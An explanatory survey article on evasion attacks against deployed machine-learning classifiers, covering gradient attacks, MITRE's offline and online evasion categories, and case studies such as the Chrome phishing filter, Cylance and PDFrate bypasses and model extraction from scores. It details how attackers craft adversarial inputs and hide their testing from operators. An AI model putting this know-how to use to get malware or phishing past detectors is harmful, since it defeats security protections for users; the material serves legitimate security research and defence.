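# Offline and online evasion attacks on deployed machine-learning classifiers

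## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the ways a model is deployed

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and a machine-learning classifier learns its sorting rule from labelled examples instead of getting it from a programmer. Companies use these classifiers for tasks where someone can gain from a wrong answer, such as filtering spam, blocking malicious files, detecting phishing pages, and checking a face against an identity card.

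In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input, such as an email, file or image, until a trained classifier mislabels it. The attacker leaves the classifier itself unchanged. Poisoning, the other well-known attack, corrupts the data from which the model learns. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the target is the deployed classifier together with the processing around it. An attacker can search for the right alteration offline, on a private copy of the model, or online, by sending attempts to the live system. How well either method works depends a good deal on how the operator has deployed the model.

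### From features to a label

Software first turns the email or photograph into a list of numbers called features, such as one number per pixel for an image or one per word for an email. The model computes a score g(x) from the features x and labels the input "bad" if the score is above a threshold and "fine" otherwise. The inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary, and the attacker needs to get a bad input across it. With more than two categories, the model usually computes one score per category and picks the highest, so the boundaries lie where two categories tie for the highest score.

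In the simplest models the score is a weighted sum plus a fixed offset. Take a toy filter with three features, weights (2, −1, 1) and offset −1:

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1

The filter flags an input when its score exceeds 0. The input (1, 1, 1) scores 2 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the filter flags it. The second feature has a negative weight, so it lowers the score, as a word common in legitimate mail would.

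Apart from its size, this example resembles a real spam filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) trained two popular kinds of filter on half a million labelled Hotmail messages. The two learn by different criteria, but both produce a set of weights and a threshold, here with just under 290,000 features. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail.

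### How large a change

Evasion would be trivial if the attacker could change everything, since they could replace a spam message with a harmless one. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change they allow. Two common ways to measure the change are the max norm, or L∞, which is the largest change to any single feature, and the Euclidean distance, or L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

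Suppose the attacker's budget against the toy filter is 0.25 in the max norm. The attacker lowers x₁ and x₃ by 0.25, because their weights are positive, and raises x₂ by 0.25, because its weight is negative. The new input (0.75, 1.25, 0.75) scores 1.5 − 1.25 + 0.75 − 1 = 0. The filter flags only scores above 0, so the input passes. A smaller budget would fail, because a budget of ε can lower this score by at most (2 + 1 + 1)ε = 4ε, and the original score was 1.

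Under the Euclidean distance, the smallest sufficient change moves each feature in proportion to its weight, by (−1/3, +1/6, −1/6). Its length is 1/√6, about 0.41, compared with 0.43 for the equal steps of 0.25. But it moves x₁ by a third, which exceeds the max-norm limit. A statement that a classifier withstands changes "up to ε" therefore means little unless the reader knows which distance is used.

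Biggio, Corona and colleagues pointed out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; posted online in 2017) that a defender can stop an input that lands exactly on the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker will push the score as low as the budget permits. With steps of 0.3, the toy input scores −0.2, which leaves some margin.

The toy filter needs a large change, a quarter of each feature's value, only because it has three features. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that if a linear model has n features and weights of average size m, changing every feature by ε in the right direction moves the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though no feature changes by more than ε. If the toy filter had 3,000 features with the same average weight and a starting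 score of 1, steps of 0.00025 would be enough. Goodfellow and his colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Changing pixels by up to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

The direction of a change to an input matters far more than its size, because random changes mostly cancel out in a weighted sum. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet the classifier still labelled about half correctly. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large made it mislabel every digit.

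### Gradients as directions

The attacker found the right direction for the toy filter by reading its weights. More generally, an attacker can use the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature changes. The toy filter is linear, so its gradient is its weights, (2, −1, 1), at every input. A neural network's gradient varies with the input, but anyone who has the model can compute it with backpropagation, the procedure also used to train the network.

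Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about the true label y. The attacker changes the input to increase the loss, which training had reduced. The symbol ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. For a bad input to the toy filter, a larger loss means a lower score, so the signs are (−1, +1, −1), and ε = 0.25 gives the same input as before. Within a max-norm budget, this step is optimal for a linear model but only approximate for a neural network, because the network's gradient changes along the step.

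The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did so for images, moving each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 at a time and clipping the result whenever it left the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the repeated attack in the form that became standard, projected gradient descent:

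xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and Π moves the input back into the allowed region if a step takes it outside.

On 50,000 photographs, Kurakin and colleagues found that the one-step attack halved a network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Larger budgets added almost nothing until the changes were big enough to spoil the picture. The repeated attack made finer changes and fooled the network more often. Mądry and colleagues restarted the repeated attack from 100,000 random points around single images and kept arriving at nearly the same loss. From these experiments they conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up well enough that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) treats the repeated attack as the standard benchmark, while *Geometry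 Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that the one-step attack underestimates a model's worst-case vulnerability.

Gradients are also of little use to an attacker where the classifier's score is flat, because the gradient there is close to zero and gives no direction. When Biggio and colleagues attacked neural networks that detect malicious PDF files, the search stalled after a few steps for most files. They got the search moving again by adding a second term to the objective, which favoured files with features similar to those of known harmless ones.

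### Where the idea came from

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date adversarial machine learning to work on spam filtering in 2004. Many accounts start with image-recognition networks in 2013 or 2014, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows the filter completely. They computed the minimum-cost set of feature changes that would bring a message's score below the threshold. Soon afterwards, Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption of complete knowledge, which they considered unrealistic.

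In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to evade classifiers. Biggio and colleagues attacked nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks, by limiting how much an input could change and searching within that limit for the lowest classifier score. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest Euclidean change that would produce it. Both methods need a model whose gradients the attacker can compute, but that model does not have to be the target. Biggio and colleagues also ran their attack on an approximate copy, trained on only 100 files that the target had labelled, and it evaded the target almost as often as the direct attack did.

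### What a deployment reveals

An attack is white-box when the attacker knows the model's internals and black-box when the attacker has access only to its inputs and outputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe a wide range of cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights. They regard white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case, and black-box attacks as more practical.

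Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker always knows what task the classifier performs, and therefore roughly what data it learned from. They add that the attacker must also have some idea which changes to an input will affect the classifier's features. This is easy with an image classifier, since everyone knows that the features are the pixels.

How much more the attacker can learn depends on where the model runs and what it returns. A cloud service that gives score access reveals a lot, because a customer who sends an input (a query) receives the model's numerical confidence along with the label. If the toy filter were such a service, raising x₁ by 0.1 would move the score from 1 to 1.2 and reveal the first weight. An attacker can therefore learn the gradient from the scores even when the model stays on the operator's servers.

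A mail filter that silently accepts or rejects messages reveals much less. The same small change to x₁ leaves the toy input flagged, so the attacker sees no difference. An attacker who sees only the filter's decision has label access. A sender may not have even that, because seeing whether a message arrived requires a mailbox behind the filter. Lowd and Meek measured how much labels help a spammer. Without feedback, a spammer who chose words well could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding at most 150 words typical of legitimate mail. A spammer who could send test messages and see whether they got through needed to add 30 words to achieve the same result.

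An attacker can be an ordinary user of a product installed on their own machine, such as an antivirus scanner. Anyone with a licence can run the scanner on as many files as they like, and the model is stored on the disk, though perhaps in a form that takes work to read. If the scanner also consults the vendor's servers, the vendor has an advantage because the attacker's copy is only part of the target.

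A model inside a phone app or a device is exposed in much the same way. *Adversarial Machine Learning 101*, a primer that accompanies a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, lists this as a separate scenario, in which the attacker takes the software apart to reach the model's code. The input often reaches the model differently, however. A scanner reads exactly the bytes the attacker wrote, whereas a phone's classifier may receive its input through a camera, under varying light and from varying angles. To test whether adversarial changes survive this, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and passed the photos to the network, which still misclassified a large fraction of them. They also fooled a phone app with a printed, altered picture of a washing machine, which they had made without access to the app's model.

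### Changes that keep the input useful

The max-norm budget comes from image research, where it stands in for the requirement that a person should still see the same picture. Mądry and colleagues chose it for that reason and said that better measures of visual similarity were still needed. For most of the classifiers that criminals care about, the requirement is instead that the attack still works after the change. Malware must still run, and a phishing page must still persuade somebody to type in a password. Dalvi and colleagues included this requirement in their model of the spammer, who will not edit a message so heavily that it stops selling the product.

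Formally, this adds a second condition to the budget. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the allowed region as the inputs that satisfy both a bound on the distance and the domain's rules for a valid, uncorrupted input. The rules can restrict the attacker more than the bound does. If the toy filter's features can only increase, raising x₁ or x₃ doesn't help the attacker, and x₂ has to rise from 1 to 2, four times the step that was enough before.

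Biggio and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in each file's structure. Removing an embedded object tends to corrupt a PDF, while adding one is easy, so they allowed only additions and measured the attacker's budget in added keywords. Even with this restriction, the linear detector missed nearly every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions when its threshold was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files.

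Other rules restrict attackers more. Adding code that never executes can change the verdict of a detector that reads the file, but Biggio and Roli note that it has no effect on one that runs the program and watches its behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks designed for images produce inputs that could not exist when applied unchanged to network traffic. They also note that a gradient attack returns a list of feature values, and the attacker still has to build a working program that has them, a difficulty that is mostly hidden when the inputs are images.

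Valid changes need not be small, either. An attacker can make large changes to a malicious file because nobody inspects it for edits, and a spammer can append a hundred words below the sales pitch. Even with images, some attackers drastically change one part and leave most of the picture alone. Kurakin and colleagues cite printed spectacle frames that fooled face-recognition systems this way.

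## What makes an evasion attack offline or online

To find a change to an input that evades a classifier, an attacker tests candidates on a model. In an offline evasion attack, this model is a local copy, meaning any model the attacker can run privately in place of the target, so the target's operator sees none of the testing. In an online evasion attack, the attacker sends inputs to the live system, either to search for such a change or only to replay inputs they already found offline.

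### The 2020 matrix

The terms "offline" and "online" evasion attack come from the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems. Microsoft and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, released it on 22 October 2020 with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. In an earlier Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 businesses said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Microsoft wrote the matrix for security analysts, who watch a company's systems for intruders, and modelled it on ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods that most analysts already used. In both catalogues, the columns are "tactics", such as gaining access or avoiding detection, and the entries in each column are "techniques".

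MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) places evasion attacks in the column on avoiding detection and defines them as inputs that keep a model from positively identifying a sample. It has separate entries for offline and online evasion but defines neither. Both entries list the same four methods, which are simple transformations, common corruptions, adversarial examples and "happy strings" (text that makes a bad input look harmless), so the difference can't lie in how the attacker changes the input. The case studies published with the matrix are a better guide because they apply the two terms to actual operations.

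### The Azure exercise

The clearest example in MITRE's *Case Studies Page* is an exercise by a Microsoft red team, a group that attacks its own company's systems to find weaknesses. The team wanted to disrupt an internal service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. It gathered information about the model, used a valid account to find the model file and training data, and "performed an offline evasion attack by methodically searching for adversarial examples". It then replayed those examples through an exposed API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to the service. MITRE calls this step an online evasion attack, and it achieved the team's goal.

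MITRE's *ATlAS* (2020), a later and more detailed account, divides the exercise into eight steps. It adds that the team copied the model and data out of the network before beginning the search, and tested the adversarial examples on the live API before using them in the attack. The operator could therefore have noticed the intrusion, the test submissions or the final attack, but not the search. MITRE gives no number of examples and no success rate, so the exercise is good evidence that the sequence is practical but doesn't show how often a replay succeeds.

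The "offline evasion attack" in this story worked against a model file the team had, not a system in use. The service was harmed only when the team sent the results to the API. In practice, an offline attack is one stage of a longer operation.

### The Edge AI exercise

Microsoft's red team also attacked a new product for running AI "at the edge", on devices near the source of the data rather than in a data centre. MITRE reports that the team queried a publicly available version of the model, rather than stealing a model file, and studied the answers. It then built an automated system that kept altering an image until the model misclassified it, while keeping the changes too small for a person to notice. The product misclassified the altered image too.

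MITRE labels the search offline evasion, followed by online evasion of the product, because the queries went to the public version, even though sending queries and watching answers resembles an online attack. It is uncertain how close the public version was to the product's model, since MITRE later described it as a "base model", and companies often train a base model further before they ship it. It is also unclear where the public version ran. If another company hosted it, that company could have logged every query, but the product's makers would still have seen none of them.

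An early draft of the matrix included a different edge exercise, by the engineering company Bosch. According to MITRE, the Bosch team fed synthetic data into the sensor of an internal system to extract its model, crafted adversarial examples on the extracted copy, and replayed them through the same sensor. The team crafted the examples offline, but could not have started without first querying the target. The researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email filter also built their copy from the live product's outputs.

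### How ATLAS divides the same ground

MITRE has since replaced the matrix with ATLAS (version 2026.07 as of summer 2026). The phrase "online evasion attack" still appears in the ATLAS account of the Azure exercise, but MITRE now sorts techniques by what the attacker is doing. It calls making the altered input "Craft Adversarial Data", checking that it works "Verify Attack", and using it "Evade AI Model".

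Crafting has several variants, which differ mainly in the attacker's access:

- In white-box optimisation, the attacker has the whole target model and optimises the input on it directly. MITRE considers the resulting examples the most effective.
- In black-box optimisation, the attacker can only send queries. This needs far less access, but it takes more queries and generally works less well.
- In black-box transfer, the attacker does white-box optimisation on one or more "proxy models", ATLAS's term for stand-ins for the target, and relies on the result also fooling the target.
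- In manual modification, the attacker edits the input by hand, guided by knowledge of the model or by trial and error.

MITRE also grades how well established each technique is. Manual modification has the top grade, "Realized", while the three automated variants have the next grade down, "Demonstrated".

In these terms, the Azure team did white-box optimisation, then verification, then evasion. MITRE classifies the Edge AI team's search as black-box optimisation, but the fit is slightly awkward because the team searched on a public version of the model, whereas MITRE's general description of the technique includes a warning that the attacker may be using an API that the victim monitors. The name of a crafting technique therefore does not establish whether the operator could have watched the search.

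MITRE cares about the distinction between offline and online attacks because a defender can hardly respond to something that happens on another person's computer. It describes offline techniques as "difficult to mitigate", and notes that an attacker with a copy of the model can craft and verify attacks where their behaviour is hard to detect. In its guidance for ranking the severity of machine-learning vulnerabilities, Microsoft also says that attackers who have extracted a copy can develop new attacks on the deployed model "entirely offline".

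Verification makes the defender's job harder, because the attacker needs only a few queries, or none if they have a copy of the model, and can then choose when to attack. If many devices run the same model, one successful check may be enough for all of them. MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defensive measures links attacks to the files, traffic and other traces they involve. Its pages for *Verify Attack* and *Black-Box Optimization* list no such traces yet. That may only mean that nobody has added them, since both pages invite contributions.

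### Where the search happens and where the input ends up

The terms "offline" and "online" conflate where an attacker searches for an evasive input with where they use it. In the Azure exercise, the attackers searched offline and used the result online, so the operation included both kinds of attack. A spammer who keeps sending test messages through a live filter both searches and attacks online. Much academic research involves an offline search and no live use. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, attacked networks they had trained themselves.

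Any attack that harms the target has to reach it eventually, so real operations differ most in where the attacker searches for an input that evades the classifier. The location also affects how many failed attempts the attacker can tolerate. On a local copy, a million failures use only computing time. On the live system, each failure is a query that the operator can record. The target labels some of these as bad, and these flagged queries may lead to measures against the sender.

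### White-box and black-box

An offline attack can be black-box and an online attack can be white-box, although people often assume the reverse. The Azure and face-identification searches were both offline and white-box, but the Edge AI search was offline and relied only on inputs and outputs. When the Azure team replayed its examples through the API, it was attacking online with complete knowledge of the model.

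Whether an attack counts as white-box or black-box also depends on which model is meant. In an exercise against a commercial face-identification service, MITRE's own red team trained a proxy model on open data and used it to design a pattern that would make the service mistake one person for another. MITRE files the design work as white-box optimisation, which fits the proxy, since the team had full access to it. The attack was black-box with respect to the service itself, because the team had only an ordinary account there.

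### Digital and physical

An evasion attack is online if the live system processes the attacker's input, whether or not that input travels over the internet. The MITRE team printed its pattern and placed it in front of the camera, which was an online attack because the live service processed the resulting image. Somebody who wears printed spectacle frames to evade a face-recognition camera is also attacking online, even if the camera has no network connection.

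The offline part of such an attack can include preparing for physical conditions. The team used expectation over transformation, which optimises the pattern's average effect over many simulated changes, such as different angles and lighting, instead of its effect in a single image. An attacker could also photograph the printed pattern at home and run the photographs through the proxy. This physical testing would still be offline.

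### "Online" in the sense of a stream

Computer scientists also call a problem "online" when the data arrive one item at a time and each decision is final. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) studies evasion in this sense. In its example, an attacker sits between a car's sensors and its control system. The attacker may tamper with at most k of the n inputs that pass by, because each extra attempt raises the risk of detection, and cannot return to an input after letting it through.

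Choosing which inputs to attack is then a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must hire or reject each one immediately. The proposed algorithm, Virtual+, first observes t inputs without attacking them and keeps a list of the k highest values, where an input's value is the loss that attacking it would cause. It then attacks any input whose value is at least the lowest on the list, and replaces that lowest value with the new one. It stops after k attacks. Suppose k is 2 and the observed values are 3, 7 and 5. The list is then 7 and 5, so the attacker ignores a 4 but attacks a 6, which replaces the 5 and raises the minimum for the next attack to 6.

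Mladenovic and colleagues proved that, on long streams in random order and with the true values known, the attacker can expect at least 42.7% of the best possible total when k is 2, and 47.7% when k is 4. The benchmark is an "offline algorithm", where "offline" means that it sees the whole stream before choosing, not that it uses a private copy of the target. In their experiments, the attacker could not query the target and made the adversarial examples on a surrogate, a local copy that only approximates the target. Such an attack is online in the streaming sense, but its preparation would count as offline under the matrix.

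"Online evasion attack" can also refer to attacks on streaming input. *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (2022) covers models that process a sequence step by step, where the attacker has to alter each input before knowing the next and does better by predicting later inputs. Research on defences uses the terms differently. *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (2022) uses "offline defense" when the attacker made the adversarial examples without knowing of any defence, and "online defense" when the attacker knows about the defence and tries to beat it. The second case is usually called an adaptive attack, and a researcher can run it entirely on a private copy of the model.

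### Hard cases

An evasion attack is offline if the attacker works on a local copy of the classifier and the operator cannot see the attempts. Both conditions held in the Azure exercise, but one can hold without the other.

An attacker who tests files against antivirus software on their own disconnected machine is searching offline. Although the software is the real product, it is still a local copy, because the target is the software on the victims' computers, and the vendor can't see the tests. The attack goes online when the malware reaches a victim. If the product normally consults the vendor's servers, a file that passes the disconnected version may be detected on a connected computer.

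When software on the attacker's machine reports to its maker, whether the attack is offline or online depends on what the software sends. In one of MITRE's case studies, researchers attacked a Kaspersky product that extracted features from each file on the user's computer and sent them to a detector in the cloud for a decision. Every scan was a query to the live system, even though the file never had to leave the attacker's machine. A product that decides locally and informs the vendor afterwards is harder to classify. It meets only half of the definition of an offline attack, because the model is a local copy but the vendor can see the testing. It seems best to treat this case as online, since the vendor can investigate the sender or update the model before the attack arrives. If the software stores its reports until it next has a connection, the vendor may later learn even of a search done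 on a disconnected machine.

**Third-party scanning sites** such as VirusTotal run an uploaded file through many vendors' scanners and show the verdicts. Testing malware this way is not offline, because the uploads can reach the vendors, perhaps only after a delay, even though the attacker never contacts them. MITRE describes a case, which it classifies as poisoning rather than evasion, in which somebody used a code-altering tool to produce many variants of one ransomware program and uploaded them to such a platform. Several vendors began to classify the variants as that ransomware, although most of the files would not run. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed the surge and found that all the samples had the same compile time and shared between 74% and 98% of their code. An attacker who tests malware by uploading a long series of near-identical files would leave a similar trail,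 which might train the target to recognise the final version.

A search on **an exact copy that is one version out of date** is still offline, because the copy's age doesn't change what the operator sees. But the operator's update has turned the exact copy into a surrogate. In the toy filter from earlier, the old version had weights (2, −1, 1) and offset −1. The input (0.75, 1.25, 0.75) scored exactly 0 and passed, and the more cautious (0.7, 1.3, 0.7) scored −0.2. If retraining changes the second weight from −1 to −0.9, the first input scores 0.125 and is flagged, while the second scores −0.07 and still passes. If the weight changes to −0.5 instead, the filter flags both. A margin helps against small updates, but an attacker who has only the old copy can't know how large the update was.

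When an attacker searches offline for a long time and then makes a single live check, the search is offline and the check is a very small online attack. The operator receives one query, which may look ordinary. If the check fails, the attacker may adjust the local copy of the classifier, search again and send another query. MITRE's description of black-box transfer allows for this, since the attacker may feed the verification results back into the proxy's training. Most people would still call the search offline after two such rounds and nobody would after two thousand, but there is no natural point in between at which the name should change.

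### Two scales

These cases are easier to describe on two scales than as "offline" or "online". One scale is how closely the attacker's copy matches the target. The target's current model with all its surrounding processing ranks highest, followed by an older version, a public base model, and a proxy the attacker trained on similar data. A copy trained on the target's answers can fall almost anywhere on this scale, depending on how many answers the attacker collected. The other scale is how visible the testing is, from a disconnected machine, through delayed reports and shared uploads, to thousands of queries on a monitored interface.

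The four exercises compare as follows.

| Exercise | Model used for the search | What the operator could have seen before the final attack |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | The target's own model file | The intrusion, the copying of files and the test submissions |
| Edge AI | A public version of the model | Possibly nothing |
| Bosch | A copy extracted through the sensor | The synthetic data used for the extraction |
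| Face identification | A proxy trained on open data | Queries that revealed which people the service could identify |

An attacker often has to trade fidelity to the target against exposure to its operator. Searching on the live system guarantees fidelity but exposes every attempt. Training a proxy on public data exposes nothing, but the proxy may match the target poorly. Querying the target to train a better copy falls between the two, because the operator can see the queries but they come before there are any adversarial examples to look for. The Azure team avoided the trade-off during its search by taking the model file, which required a conventional break-in that ordinary network security might have caught.

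## How an attacker gets a local copy

The Azure team had to steal the target's model file, but companies also ship classifiers inside browsers and antivirus products, where anyone who installs the software gets the model. If the model stays on a server, the attacker has to rebuild it from published information or from its outputs. MITRE lists both methods in ATLAS and grades them "Demonstrated". It also lists using a ready-made model as a stand-in, but grades that only "Feasible".

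### Models shipped to users

An attacker needs some reverse-engineering skill to use a shipped model but doesn't need to send any live queries, so the operator sees only an ordinary download or purchase. In *Protecting the Protector*, a set of slides on Microsoft's Defender antivirus, Parikh (2018) weighs the risk of this undetected testing against the benefit of having a model on the customer's machine that works without a connection.

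**Chrome's phishing filter** runs on the user's computer and scores the pages they visit. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, studied the filter when Chrome had over a billion users. They ran Chromium, the browser's open-source development version, under a debugger, found the function that computes the score and read the model from memory. It had 2,130 rules, which it combined as follows:

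L = W₁ + W₂P₂ + … + W₂₁₃₀P₂₁₃₀

score = eᴸ / (1 + eᴸ)

Each P is the product of the values of one to four features, such as whether a certain phrase appears on the page, and each W is a weight. The second formula turns the sum L into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.5, Chrome treats the page as legitimate. Otherwise, it sends the page's address to Google's servers for a further check. A page that evades the local model therefore also avoids the server check.

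Google stored only hashes of the features to hide them. A hash is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, so an attacker instead hashes likely phrases and web addresses and looks for matches. Liang and colleagues recovered 815 of the 1,009 features, nearly all by this method, and could then read 1,807 of the rules (84.8%) in full.

They then altered 100 recent phishing pages in two ways, each of which got all 100 past the filter. One way was to add features that lower the score. When they added only features of the page's structure, they needed 2.2 on average and never more than six. The other way was to remove features that raise the score, which took at most five removals. Adding six phrases to an imitation of a bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. In terms of L, this is a drop from about 6.6 to −1.0, or roughly 1.25 per phrase.

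Liang and colleagues report no reply from Google. They discuss an earlier argument by Google's developers that a phisher could not evade its server-side classifier while keeping a page useful and similar in appearance to the original. Liang and colleagues answer that this argument fails for a model on the user's machine, because a phisher who knows which phrases count can add them as invisible text. Google later gave Chrome a neural network that classifies an image of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested it in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* and found that altered pages could bypass it completely while keeping their visual appeal to victims.

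**Cylance's malware detector** ran on customers' computers too. According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the product computed 7,000 features of a program file and passed them through apparently a small neural network, which gave a score from −1 (malicious) to 1 (harmless). Researchers at Skylight, a security company, wrote a short program that called the product's own scoring code. This let them score any file in private before they understood how the model worked.

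A second model could override the first. It compared each file with a few dozen stored profiles of known programs, and a file close enough to a profile received that profile's verdict. The researchers considered making malware resemble a trusted profile, but soon gave up because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change.

The profiles still led Skylight to guess that Cylance had made exceptions for certain programs because the main model had once misjudged them, and that later retraining might have biased the model towards text found in those programs. When Skylight added text from one such program to a known hacking tool, the main model's score for the tool rose from −0.85 to above 0.99. After similar treatment, 88.54% of 384 malicious files passed as harmless, though Skylight never confirmed its explanation of the bias.

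The product's maker, BlackBerry (2019), replied three days after the disclosure that this was "not a universal bypass" and affected one component in certain circumstances. Skylight had run altered files on machines protected by the product, and nothing blocked them. The CERT Coordination Center's notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives a reported success rate of about 85%, and 50% from Cylance's internal tests. The Center considers the attacker's effort low at either rate, which seems right, since an attacker with a local copy can discard the files that fail.

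BlackBerry added checks for tampering to the code that reads features, strengthened the model against features that carry too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It then asked SE Labs, a testing company, to check the fix. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the latest version of CylancePROTECT, the business edition, caught every variation SE Labs tried. One day later, Skylight wrote that the attack still worked on the home edition, but said it had been unable to check the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published attack, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering.

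### Features on the user's machine, model in the cloud

Some products compute features on the customer's computer and send them to a model in the cloud, as in MITRE's Kaspersky case. The attacker can then take the feature code from the software but has to reconstruct the model. Kaspersky tested this attack itself in 2021, on a neural network it had built to resemble its product's model.

Kaspersky trained this network on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. It set the threshold so that the network flagged only one harmless file in 100,000. At that threshold, the network caught about 60% of malware. As a baseline, the company ran a white-box attack that could only add sections to a program, since removing or changing existing ones might break it. After the attack, the network missed about 89% of the malicious files it had previously caught.

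Kaspersky then played an attacker who had the feature code but not the model. It collected files that were not in the original training set, computed their features, and labelled them in two ways, with a full scan by its antivirus product and with the original network alone. A real customer would see only the full scan's result. Kaspersky trained several networks on these labels, with layers that differed in number and size from the original's. It then used gradients to attack these networks and tried the results on the original. The attack worked about as well as the white-box one, and sometimes better, but needed more gradient steps.

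A real attacker would have to make one live query for each file in the training collection, which Kaspersky describes only as large. The vendor could notice one customer scanning so much varied malware, but security researchers and other vendors also scan large malware collections.

Two details make the result less alarming. For simplicity, Kaspersky switched on string features directly, without finding text that would produce exactly those values, so the success rates apply partly to lists of features rather than finished programs. The company also points out that its products combine the model with other detectors and human analysts, so fooling the model alone does not get malware through.

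Kaspersky also looked for a single addition that would work on most files, as Skylight's had against Cylance. It averaged the statistics of the sections that its attack had produced, but adding the average section removed only 17% of detections. Using several averages, one for each group of similar sections, raised this to between 25% and 30%. Against this network, an attacker would do much better by searching separately for each file, which would require the local copy every time.

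### Rebuilding a model from published information

Attackers can also build a copy from what the classifier's makers have published, with hardly any live queries. Šrndić and Laskov (2014) copied PDFrate this way in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. PDFrate was a research service on the web that scored uploaded PDF files for malware. It used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and its score was the percentage of trees that voted "malicious". Its makers had named the algorithm and its settings and described 135 of its 202 features. The training data, about 10,000 files, was also public.

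Šrndić and Laskov wrote their own code to compute the 135 features and checked it by sending test files to PDFrate and reading the details it returned. They could set 35 features freely and increase another 33. They did this by adding content that PDF readers skip but PDFrate's feature code reads, so the malicious part of each file kept working.

The study compared four hypothetical attackers to measure the value of each kind of knowledge. All four knew the features, but they differed in whether they knew the algorithm and whether they had the training data. An attacker who didn't know the algorithm used a support vector machine instead, which is a quite different kind of classifier. One without the training data used an equally large collection of other PDF files.

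Šrndić and Laskov used two methods. The first was a mimicry attack, which gives a malicious file the feature values of a harmless one. For each malicious file, they tried imitating 30 harmless files and submitted the version that did best on the local copy. The second was the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues, which works on the support vector machine but not on a random forest, because a random forest has no usable gradient.

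The attacks started with 100 malicious files, 97 of which PDFrate had scored at 100%. The table shows PDFrate's median scores after the main attacks.

| What the attacker knew | Local copy | Attack | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Support vector machine, other data | Mimicry | 42% |
| Features | Support vector machine, other data | Gradient | 34% |
| Features and algorithm | Random forest, other data | Mimicry | 37% |
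| Features and training data | Support vector machine, PDFrate's data | Gradient | 29% |
| All three | Random forest, PDFrate's data | Mimicry | 28% |

Attackers who knew only the features achieved most of the drop. For mimicry, also knowing the algorithm lowered the median by 5 points, and having the training data lowered it by another 9. Having the training data improved the gradient attack by 5 points. Šrndić and Laskov conclude that features matter most and training data comes second. But all of their attackers knew the features, so the experiment shows only that this knowledge can be enough, not how badly an attacker would do without it.

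PDFrate's makers set no official threshold for calling a file malicious. With a threshold of 50%, at least about three quarters of the files would have passed in every attack except mimicry by an attacker who knew only the features. The operator could have seen the early test files and then 100 finished files per attack, but not the search that produced them. Šrndić and Laskov acknowledge that few commercial products would be such easy targets, because PDFrate was unusually well documented and its makers did not retrain the model regularly.

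An operator may get some warning even when the attacker builds a copy from public material. MITRE notes that a company may host the data or models itself and therefore have some record of who downloaded them.

### Reading a model from its scores

Copying a deployed model by querying it and studying the answers is called model extraction. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes it from stealing the model file. In the simplest case, scores give away everything. Suppose that the attacker knows that the toy filter is a weighted sum of three features and can send it any values. Four queries are enough:

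- (0, 0, 0) scores −1, which is the offset.
- (1, 0, 0) scores 1, so the weight of x₁ is 1 − (−1) = 2.
- (0, 1, 0) scores −2, so the weight of x₂ is −2 − (−1) = −1.
- (0, 0, 1) scores 0, so the weight of x₃ is 0 − (−1) = 1.

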